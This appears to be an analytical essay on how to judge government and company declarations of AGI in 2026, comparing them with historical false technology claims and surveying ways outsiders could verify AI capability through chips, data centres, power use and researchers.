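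Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He gave no example, but looking for one is the right kind of test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that nobody could judge the claim either way without a stable definition. Strictly speaking, she is right, but some definitions give a clear enough answer. Astra easily meets the lowest level of the Google DeepMind scale, which the chatbots of 2023 already met. Nobody has shown that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

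Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet checked the proof when AGI Society wrote about it on 10 September. If it holds up, it is stronger evidence of extraordinary ability than any benchmark. But OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several, and a government with a dozen specialised systems would be tempted to do that.

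### What the speakers stood to gain

Huang went straight from the arrival of AGI to the next 400,000 processors in his post, which makes his interest plain. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, and it profits whenever a customer decides that more computing power will bring more intelligence. It also had a direct interest in OpenAI. *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) had reported the investment plan a year earlier.

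Huang had already declared AGI twice before September, by Fortune's count (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Someone who makes the same announcement about several generations of models, each time when it suits his business, gives listeners little reason to change their minds. His announcement would be stronger evidence if he had ever said that a new model was not AGI.

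Brockman's position was more mixed. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to look like the winner of the race. Walsh thought the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But OpenAI's leaders did not give a consistent message. Shortly before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said a declaration would have no significance, though he allowed that AGI was "sort of" here. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

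Investors did not react as if AGI had arrived. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, attributed the rise to OpenAI having the leading model again for the first time in about a year, an explanation that does not depend on AGI.

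Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to watch real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon tend to save less and borrow more, which raises real rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates, so growth of 10 percent a year should bring them close to 10 percent. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added very little.

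This is decent evidence that investors did not expect an economic explosion. It's weaker evidence about Astra itself, because investors can be wrong and a system could match people on most cognitive tasks but still take years to change the economy.

### Trump's new name for artificial intelligence

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would from now on call AI "super intelligence". He said this was a "much more accurate term" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Fox News, he also claimed a large lead over China and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, found no official transcript that day, and news outlets' transcriptions differ in places.

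The order that followed Trump's remark shows that he was not making the largest AI claim of any head of state. Read literally, the remark could seem to be that claim, because researchers consider superintelligence a step beyond AGI.

Trump signed the executive order on 29 September, hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. The executives also signed their own accord on "SI", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text of the order, which is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" and has three relevant parts.

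1. The first section gives the reasons. It describes today's most advanced systems as doing much more than imitating human intelligence, and states that "they increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".
2. The second section tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. They don't have to change old regulations or contracts.
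3. The third section defines the new terms. They mean exactly the technologies that an existing American law already calls artificial intelligence.

The law's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Film recommenders, spam filters and weather models all fit it. The order now calls all of them "Super Intelligence", though none had to improve to get that label.

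The first section does contain something like a claim, but the phrases "increasingly represent" and "a new era" don't commit the government to anything testable. The section also makes the doubtful historical claim that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This is doubtful because the researchers who coined the term in 1955 hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence.

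The change was probably a response to public opinion at home. The Hindustan Times article describes it as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans wanted stricter rules for AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," at the launch of America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about government services. The White House also used the new term to describe the site (MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*).

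The renaming could still mislead people who follow official statements. An agency that announces in 2027 that it has "deployed Super Intelligence" may mean that it has bought a chatbot. Foreign officials who know only the term's usual meaning could read the announcement as a claim to have superhuman machines, and some might act on it.

The definition may also change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". If Congress ever adopts one that requires machines to outperform people, the same sentence in an agency's report will become a claim that machines do so, and it will need evidence.

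Outside the United States, the closest thing to an official declaration of AGI is still a 2024 claim by a state-backed Beijing institute, which presented Tong Tong, an animated child, as the first general intelligent agent. No Chinese minister or ministry seems to have made that claim on the country's behalf.

### When a declaration had a price

For almost seven years, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft in which a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If AGI arrived, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from its first announcement to its end.

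OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. They needed a more precise definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold has little to do with intelligence, but a court could have tried to apply it.

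In October 2025 the companies agreed on a judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. A declaration that passed would have had these effects:

- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could have sold access to its models through other companies' cloud services.
- OpenAI would no longer have owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, although it would have spread the payments it already owed over a longer time.
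- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if this happened before 2030.

Microsoft would have kept the right to use the models and products themselves until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so the clause already mattered less by then.

This is the closest anyone has come to an agreed procedure for checking a claim of AGI. Two parties with opposing interests agreed in advance who would decide, so neither could settle the question by announcing AGI. Its weaknesses were that the companies did not publish the definition in their contract and that the panel apparently never had a declaration to judge.

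Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the AGI definition and process were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. Under the terms of 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI keeps paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

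When Brockman talked about the AGI era in September, nothing in the published terms depended on whether he was right, because the clause that might once have sent such a statement to a panel of experts had been removed in April. His remarks were probably too loose to have counted as a formal declaration under the old contract, but his lawyers would surely have wanted to review them while the clause was in force. Likewise, nothing depends on whether a government's declaration of AGI is right, unless the government has signed a treaty or contract that attaches consequences to the claim.

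### A forecasting question about an official declaration

In December 2025, an American forecasting site opened a question on almost exactly the subject of empty declarations, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). The deadline was 31 July 2026. When it opened, neither the United States nor China had claimed AGI. For the answer to be Yes, a statement had to meet four conditions:

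1. It came from an official source, such as a head of government, a minister, an agency or a spokesman, who was speaking in an official capacity.
2. The public could find it, in a speech, on a government website or in major news reports.
3. It used the words "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI".
4. It clearly claimed that the government, or any organisation based in the country, had achieved AGI, and the official presented this as a formal announcement or a major claim.

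The question would have resolved as Yes even if the claim was a complete fabrication, and forecasters were told to consider political incentives as well as technical progress. This was sensible, because nobody could have resolved a question about whether the claim was true without a generally accepted test for AGI. The background note shows that the definitions are easy to confuse. It gives "Level 2" of the Google DeepMind scale the description that belongs to Level 1, though this error could not have changed the answer.

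The fourth condition was broader than it looks, because a government did not have to build anything. If an American cabinet secretary had announced that "OpenAI has achieved AGI", or a Chinese minister had said the same of DeepSeek, the answer would have been Yes. An official declaration is probably most likely to happen this way, because the official only has to repeat a company's claim as a point of national pride.

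Other rules made a Yes harder to get. A passing remark by an official that a system was "practically AGI" would not count, and neither would a French minister's statement that the Americans had AGI. Declarations of "superintelligence" did not count unless they also mentioned AGI, so a president could have claimed superhuman machines without resolving the question as Yes.

None of the 2026 statements meets the question's criteria. Huang and Brockman are not officials, and their September statements came after the deadline, as did Trump's order. Unless a minister made a formal claim that the press did not report, the correct answer was No. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since ended, and its site is now a read-only archive.

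That result should reassure forecasters only a little. The question covered about seven months and closed five weeks before OpenAI's president made a claim that officials could repeat. If it had run until December, one enthusiastic sentence from a cabinet secretary at the Astra launch could have changed the outcome, even if no government had acquired anything new.

An earlier, similar Metaculus question about companies, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, drew 107 forecasters and resolved as No. Companies might have been expected to claim AGI before governments, since they are closer to the technology and have investors to impress. Individuals had already made the claim. In 2024 an OpenAI employee said the company had achieved AGI, arguing that its systems were better than most people at most tasks, but nobody took this as the company's position.

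Eight months after the Metaculus question expired, Brockman came close to claiming AGI. If the question had covered 2026, forecasters could have disagreed about whether his statement counted. The president of a major laboratory had told the press that his company's new model might be the one that history remembers as AGI, but "not unreasonable to feel" is arguably not a claim to have developed anything. Metaculus would have had to decide, and forecasters who had predicted the event correctly might have lost points over the wording.

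Trump's order would complicate a forecasting question about government claims of AGI in 2027. Executive agencies are now supposed to avoid "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so an agency that follows the order strictly could hardly write out the full name of AGI. Trump and his cabinet can still use the term in speeches, but the country most likely to make the claim has moved its official vocabulary away from the term that the RAND question required. Adding "super intelligence" to the accepted terms would not solve the problem, because any federal press release about a new chatbot could then settle the question.

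## What the cases have in common and what harm false claims did

If an official declared AGI tomorrow, forecasters could record the declaration without learning whether it was true. People eventually found out whether most of the older claims were true, after a week in one case and almost three years in another.

| Claim | Apparent motive | What outsiders could check | Who exposed or confirmed it | Time taken | Outcome |
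|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1947: hint of an atomic bomb | Looking equal to America | Nothing before a test | American air sampling, after the first test | 22 months | False, later true |
| Argentina, 1951: controlled fusion | Cheap power, prestige | Only its plausibility | Argentine scientists sent by Perón | 20 months | False |
| Soviet Union, 1953: hydrogen bomb | New leader's wish to look strong | Debris in the air | American scientists | 12 days | Nearly true |
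| Britain, 1958: fusion in ZETA | Prestige, eager reporters | Published measurements | A physicist at the same laboratory | 16 weeks | False, withdrawn |
| Soviet Union, 1959: mass-produced missiles | Pressure on the West | Launch sites, once satellites could see them | American satellites and a Soviet spy | 31 months | False |
| India, 1998: 43-kiloton hydrogen bomb | Status, deterrence | Seismic waves | Foreign seismologists, then the site's former director | Still disputed | Probably fell well short |
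| China, 2003: home-grown chip | Money, prestige | The chip, if they could get one | Whistleblowers | Almost 3 years | False |
| North Korea, January 2016: hydrogen bomb | Deterrence | Seismic waves | Foreign seismologists | Days | Probably false |
| North Korea, September 2017: hydrogen bomb | Deterrence | Seismic waves | Nobody, as to the type of bomb | Size within days | Plausible |
| Russia, 2020: effective vaccine | Being first | Early results, weeks later | The main trial, then other countries' records | 6 months | Right, but a guess when made |
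| Iran, 2023: quantum processor | Prestige | A photograph | A former American official, among others | 1 week | False |
| Chinese AI companies, 2026: near-frontier models | Customers, investors | Models anyone could download | American and British government testers | About 3 weeks | Real, overstated by months |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2026: arrival of AGI | Sales, investment | Benchmarks and public use | Nobody, for want of an agreed test | Unsettled | Depends on the definition |
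| United States, 2026: "super intelligence" | Public opinion | The text of the order | The order's own definition | 1 week | Old technology renamed |

Foreigners quickly settled whether a claim was true when the evidence reached them without an insider's help, as windblown debris, a photograph or a publicly downloadable file. Otherwise, someone inside the country usually had to expose the problem. Bancora in Argentina, Rose at Harwell, Santhanam in India and the people who exposed the Hanxin chip all came from the country whose claim they undermined, and most came from the institution or programme that had made it. So if a government declares AGI, it is worth watching whether its own engineers can still speak openly and whether any of them leave.

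### What the speakers believed

Khrushchev is the only leader in the table who almost certainly knew that his claim was false. North Korea's leaders may also have known that their January 2016 claim was false, but outsiders cannot know what Kim's engineers had told him.

Other leaders repeated what they had been told. Perón trusted Richter, and the ministries and the city of Shanghai trusted Chen Jin, at least in the official version. Chen was bluffing, but the officials who promoted his chip probably believed in it. Malenkov, Putin and Cockcroft made premature claims about real programmes, though Cockcroft mentioned his doubt. Trump's "super intelligence" and the Beijing institute's description of an animated child as a general intelligent agent were new labels for unchanged technology.

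India's case doesn't fit neatly into any category. Its scientists probably believed the 43-kiloton figure when they gave it, but the government later defended the figure when its own test-site director disputed it. A claim can start as an honest mistake and become closer to a bluff as contrary evidence comes in.

A forecaster should expect different outcomes a year later from different kinds of claim. Malenkov's bomb worked four days after his speech and Putin's vaccine passed its trial, so a premature claim often comes true, but Richter's reactor was never going to work. An empty declaration of AGI seems more likely to come from a minister who is deceived, impatient or using a generous definition than from a leader who knows the claim is baseless, because the term is vague and the people building AGI have strong reasons to impress their superiors.

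### Why the table gives no base rate

Eight of the fourteen claims in the table were false, or probably false, when they were made. The claims were chosen because they are interesting, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments' technology claims are false.

Remembered cases can make false claims look much more common than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments make 100 technology claims and 90 are true. Historians and journalists remember 80 percent of the false ones, because a fake makes a good story, and 5 percent of the true ones. About 64 percent of the remembered claims would then be false, compared with 10 percent of all the claims.

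1. Remembered false claims: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
2. Remembered true claims: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5.
3. Share of remembered claims that are false: 8 ÷ 12.5 = 64 percent.

Somebody who learned from the famous cases would think governments wrong about two times in three, when they were wrong one time in ten.

Many true claims have been forgotten in this way. In August 1957, TASS truthfully announced that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile, and few people remember it as a case of honesty. Soviet physicists were right about their tokamak in 1968. Governments also regularly announce satellites, reactors and drug approvals, and nearly all of these announcements are true.

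Governments sometimes keep their successes secret. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in 1949, and the United States hid how well it could track Soviet submarines. Governments that gain more from secrecy than from boasting do not declare, so those that do declare are not a fair sample of those that have the capability. This is a reason to trust declarations less. Another is that some fakes may never have been caught, in which case they would be recorded as true claims.

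The share of false claims also depends on how the cases are counted. Khrushchev's boasts count as one false claim if they were about mass production, but as one true and one false if the missile's test flights are a separate entry. Another author could split and merge the same cases differently and find that anywhere from a third to two thirds of the claims were false. The table is useful for seeing how people discovered that claims were false, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often claims are false.

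### Do authoritarian governments exaggerate more?

Eight of the fourteen claims came from governments that were plainly not democracies, but that proves little, for the same reasons. Economic growth figures provide better evidence because every government reports them every year. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot easily fake the light.

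According to Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the study, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with an index by the organisation Freedom House measuring how free each one was. The method works like this:

1. For each country and year, take the logarithms of reported GDP (the value of everything the economy produces) and of average brightness, so that the comparison is between percentage changes.
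2. Remove whatever is permanently different about each country, such as its geography, and whatever changed everywhere in the same year, such as the satellite.
3. Estimate how much extra GDP goes with a given increase in light, and let that number vary with how autocratic the country is.

If all regimes reported equally honestly, the number in the third step should be about the same everywhere, but Martinez found it was larger in autocracies. For example, if 10 percent more light went with 3 percent more reported GDP in a democracy (an invented figure), it would go with about 4 percent more in an autocracy. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. Over the 21 years of the data, an economy that really grew by 52 percent would appear to have grown by 75 percent.

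Night lights might track growth differently in autocracies for reasons other than false reporting, such as more heavy industry or villages that are still getting electricity. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an early draft of the study, tested these and several other explanations and found that they did not account for the gap.

The draft's most persuasive evidence is about timing. The gap widened in years of low growth and in the year before elections. Among poor countries, it appeared only after they had become too rich for a World Bank programme of grants and cheap loans, which had given their governments a reason to look poor. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for why the gap appeared or widened just when governments had more to gain from exaggerating.

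The 35 percent estimate still calls for caution. The draft, which covered fewer countries and years, put the inflation at 15 to 30 percent in the most autocratic regimes, so the estimate depends on the sample. The satellites were not designed to measure economic activity, and Bluhm and McCord (2022) found that the relationship between lights and regional growth in six countries was not constant. If lights understate growth in the kinds of places that tend to be autocracies, some of the 35 percent does not come from lying. For China, some economists find large exaggeration, while others find none or even understatement. And because the method uses democracies as its honest baseline, it misses any exaggeration that all governments share.

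For AGI, the average exaggeration matters less than where it occurred. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez explained that autocracies inflated public investment and government spending, which only they could see, but not figures that third parties could check, such as trade, which a partner country also records. The draft also found no gap among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing statistics. Autocrats seem to exaggerate where they are unlikely to be caught, as one would expect of anyone.

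The same explanation best fits the British and Indian cases, even though both countries were democracies and made claims that were wrong or probably wrong. Britain had published its measurements and had a sceptical physicist working in the same building, and it withdrew its claim in sixteen weeks. India's government settled its dispute in private. Martinez credits democracy's advantage to a free press and a legislature that can demand answers, but neither has much power over a secret weapons programme.

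A forecaster should probably trust an autocracy's claim of AGI somewhat less than a democracy's if both describe a public system. If both describe a classified one, I would expect the type of government to matter little, because voters can't check what is in a secret data centre any better than an autocracy's subjects can.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Most false claims did limited damage. Argentina wasted some money, China's ministries funded a fraudster, and Iran's navy embarrassed itself. Khrushchev's boasts did more harm, because they helped Americans justify a large missile programme. The worst outcome followed a claim that was only implied.

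In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, believing that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological or chemical). Iraq officially denied having them, and the denial was essentially true. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had had no militarily significant stocks of them since the mid-1990s. Its volume *Regime Strategic Intent* explains why Saddam did not make this clearer.

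Saddam feared Iran above all. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that his arsenal had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Once the weapons were gone, he wanted Iran to think he might still have some, and he thought the UN inspectors' inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. But he also wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required proving he had disarmed. He never resolved this contradiction, and the Survey Group judged that foreign perceptions of it contributed to his downfall.

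By late 2002 he had also wrongly persuaded himself that the Americans would not attack, since they already had the military presence they wanted in the region.

The evidence for the bluff is decent but imperfect. Much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and from Saddam himself. His cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and a former minister attributed the silence to ego. After his defeat, Saddam might well have preferred to say he had been outwitting Iran than to admit he had been too proud to reveal weakness.

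Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts less weight on Iran. Because Iraq had cheated earlier, each new admission made it look guiltier and made sanctions less likely to end, but denial kept the sanctions in place too. Saddam's officials also did not reliably follow his orders. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar by the same scholar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, notes that they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. *Sanctions with Inspectors* partly blames the United States, because it could not convincingly promise to stop punishing Iraq if Iraq complied. These explanations can all be partly true. Under any of them, the impression that Iraq had hidden weapons lasted about a decade after the weapons were gone.

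Scholars disagree about how far that impression caused the war. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and of Iraq's links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it was to preserve and extend American dominance. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro took the security view on the blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that Washington invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme that would have shifted power quickly towards Iraq. If the hegemony school is right, American leaders wanted the war for other reasons, and Saddam's ambiguity gave them a public case for it. Either way, the ambiguity made the war easier to start.

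Saddam meant his bluff about weapons of mass destruction for Iran, but the United States heard it too. A government that declares AGI to impress its voters or frighten a neighbour can't choose who believes it either. It also can't be sure of taking the claim back. Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, when he had nothing left to give up, and the invasion still came a few months later. Even after the Survey Group reported its findings, Arms Control Today quoted President Bush as saying in October 2004 that they proved Saddam had kept the means and the intent to produce such weapons.

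Proving that a country has no AGI would be even harder than proving that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors in Iraq could look for factories and warheads, but a trained model is a set of files, which is easier to hide.

### Fog, belief and speed

It is unclear whether a declaration of AGI could provoke anything as serious. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes several specialists' conflicting views on where the danger lies.

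Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Uncertainty makes this worse because each side assumes the worst, and she cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI progress is especially hard to judge because it is in code and data rather than in missiles that rivals can count. So she would prefer countries to move through this period quickly and openly.

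An empty claim of AGI would add to the uncertainty that worries Kreps. Her remedy may not work against such a claim, because it assumes that governments can see a rival's test results, computing power and other signs of progress, which a bluffing government will hide or fake. She also concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not.

Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, is less concerned with how fast AGI arrives than with what leaders think is happening. He thinks an AI race is most likely to lead to war through a preventive attack, in which one state tries to halt another's "real or imagined progress". The attacker could use anything from missiles to covert sabotage against data centres, chip factories, power lines or the researchers themselves. On this argument, a false declaration can be as dangerous as a true one if the rival believes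 it. Mueller advises a country that leads the race to avoid overselling what AGI will do for its armed forces, but admits that companies looking for investors will drown out a cautious government.

Mueller does not predict war. He points out that deterrence usually works and that leaders rarely take large risks knowingly. China might even be content to let America reach AGI first and then copy the results. Mueller worries more about small, deniable attacks, which are harder to deter and could escalate.

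Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees the speed of AI development as a danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Companies once held new models back for months, he notes, but outside testers now get days or weeks with them. He expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and fears that the balance of power could then seem to change within weeks. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first, "even with incomplete information".

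If a country's rival declared AGI, Kreps's argument would therefore favour catching up fast and in the open, while Brundage would have both sides slow down and agree on standards that outsiders can verify. Brundage's advice looks better to me if the declaration is empty, because racing to match a capability that does not exist means taking real risks for nothing. The missile gap is the obvious precedent. Iraq, however, supports Kreps and Mueller, because foreign governments had twelve years to find out what weapons it had and still got it wrong.

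James Fearon, whose theory of why states bluff came up earlier, argues in the same collection that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another, so the leverage it gave over a nuclear-armed country would be limited. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, by Henry and Shattuck, describes an October 2025 conference where participants generally thought pre-emptive strikes on data centres unlikely and expected hacking and other covert interference with AI infrastructure instead. That seems right for the United States and China, but it is less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons.

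### When people would laugh and when they might not

If a country with few advanced chips and no well-known AI laboratory declared AGI, most people would laugh, as they did at Iran's circuit board. Iran's powerful enemies take its weapons very seriously, but they treated the board as a joke because anyone could identify it and it obviously threatened nobody. A declaration based on a loose definition of AGI would have much the same effect once people read the definition, and so would a declaration from an ally that let others try the system.

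Bluffs are dangerous when they are believable. American analysts believed Khrushchev's boast because his missile had flown, and Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons was convincing because it had used chemical weapons before. A false AGI claim by the United States or China would be far more plausible than one by a small country, because both have strong models and are thought to have better ones in private. Neither is likely to be invaded over such a claim, but the more likely harm is that its rival would spend more, test its models less, become more secretive and perhaps attempt sabotage.

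A middling power could be in more danger than a weak or a strong one. Suppose a country has some good engineers, a large new data centre, a history of secret weapons work, no nuclear weapons and a stronger enemy nearby. During a crisis, its leader announces AGI and hints at military uses to make the enemy hesitate. The enemy's analysts think the claim is 90 percent likely to be false. But if their leaders believe they would lose the next war if it were true, they might decide that bombing the data centre is less dangerous than waiting to find out.

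## What outsiders could check if a country claimed AGI

Before an enemy country attacked, its analysts could look for evidence beyond the government's claim. An AI project needs chips, buildings, electricity and researchers, and outsiders can often find some of these without the government's permission. The system's output is much better evidence of what it can do, but the government decides whether outsiders see it.

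### Chips

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022. Nobody knows how many a country would need to build AGI.

A shortage of chips would weaken a country's claim to have AGI. Developers have mostly built better models by using more computing power, so a country with a few thousand chips would need a far more efficient method than anyone else has found. It would also struggle to use its AGI. If it said the system had taken over a ministry's work, for example, it would need enough chips to run thousands of copies at once. A shortage becomes weaker evidence over time, because developers need less computing power each year to match the previous year's models, so it counts more against a country that claims to be first than against one that claims to have caught up.

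Having many chips is much weaker evidence of AGI. Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and nobody has shown that it had AGI. Chips let a developer make many attempts, but outsiders can't tell from the chips whether any of them worked.

Chip counts are also poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. A method based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and one based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst who counted only legal imports and Chinese-made chips would therefore have missed about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether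 investigators detect 10 percent of the smuggling or 80 percent.

Tracing individual shipments finds only a small part of the computing hardware diverted to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. In one indictment, American prosecutors allege that a single scheme diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and those chips never enter China.

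A very large chip purchase would be hard to hide completely. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* described a secret request for chips that current and former officials had revealed. Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. This is plausible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. However, officials in a country without a free press would be less likely to talk to reporters.

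### Data centres and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Cooling plant and large power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual on so small a building |
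| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies probably do better. But the table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The electricity need not come from the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough for 100,000 H100s.

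A government could say that it had built its AGI at a secret site, and outsiders would need to know how much computing such a site could do. DeepSeek's training of V3 gives a rough idea. It took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as an H100.

1. A hidden site with 10,000 such chips could repeat the V3 run in 280 hours, or about 12 days.
2. A run 100 times as large would take the same site 28,000 hours, which is more than three years.
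3. With 100,000 chips, the larger run would take about four months.

A secret site could easily have produced a model comparable to a good one from 2024. A secret project far ahead of every public one would need a much bigger site or a much better method.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Additional research for Plan A* that if China prepared for a year before a deal with the United States to restrict AI, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* frames this more optimistically, saying that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. But the central estimate for the hidden project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had in 2025, because the scenario assumes that the world will have far more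 chips by the time of the deal. The group says its members disagreed about this and remain very uncertain.

People can also read too much into a construction site. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the Atlantic Council analyst Joe Webster suggested that a huge new military complex might hide an AGI project, although he knew of no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

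Even if a data centre is real, a satellite picture does not show whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a way to tell from the electricity supply. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. This makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly, whereas customers' questions arrive irregularly. A meter on the supply cable taking two readings a second should be enough to detect the pattern.

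In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The best way found to hide the rhythm was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. The method then missed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day it still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, disguised training needed about two to four times as much computing power to produce an equally good model.

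This method looks promising for checking compliance with a treaty, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would set off the detector. The government would also have to let someone install the meter. If it had declared AGI, the method could at best prove that the site had trained a large model, which many companies do every month.

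### Researchers

A government can disguise a building more easily than it can replace its best engineers, so outsiders could check whether well-known AI researchers have stopped publishing, left their jobs without explanation or moved to the same remote town. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States and Britain were working on an atomic bomb after noticing that their journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission.

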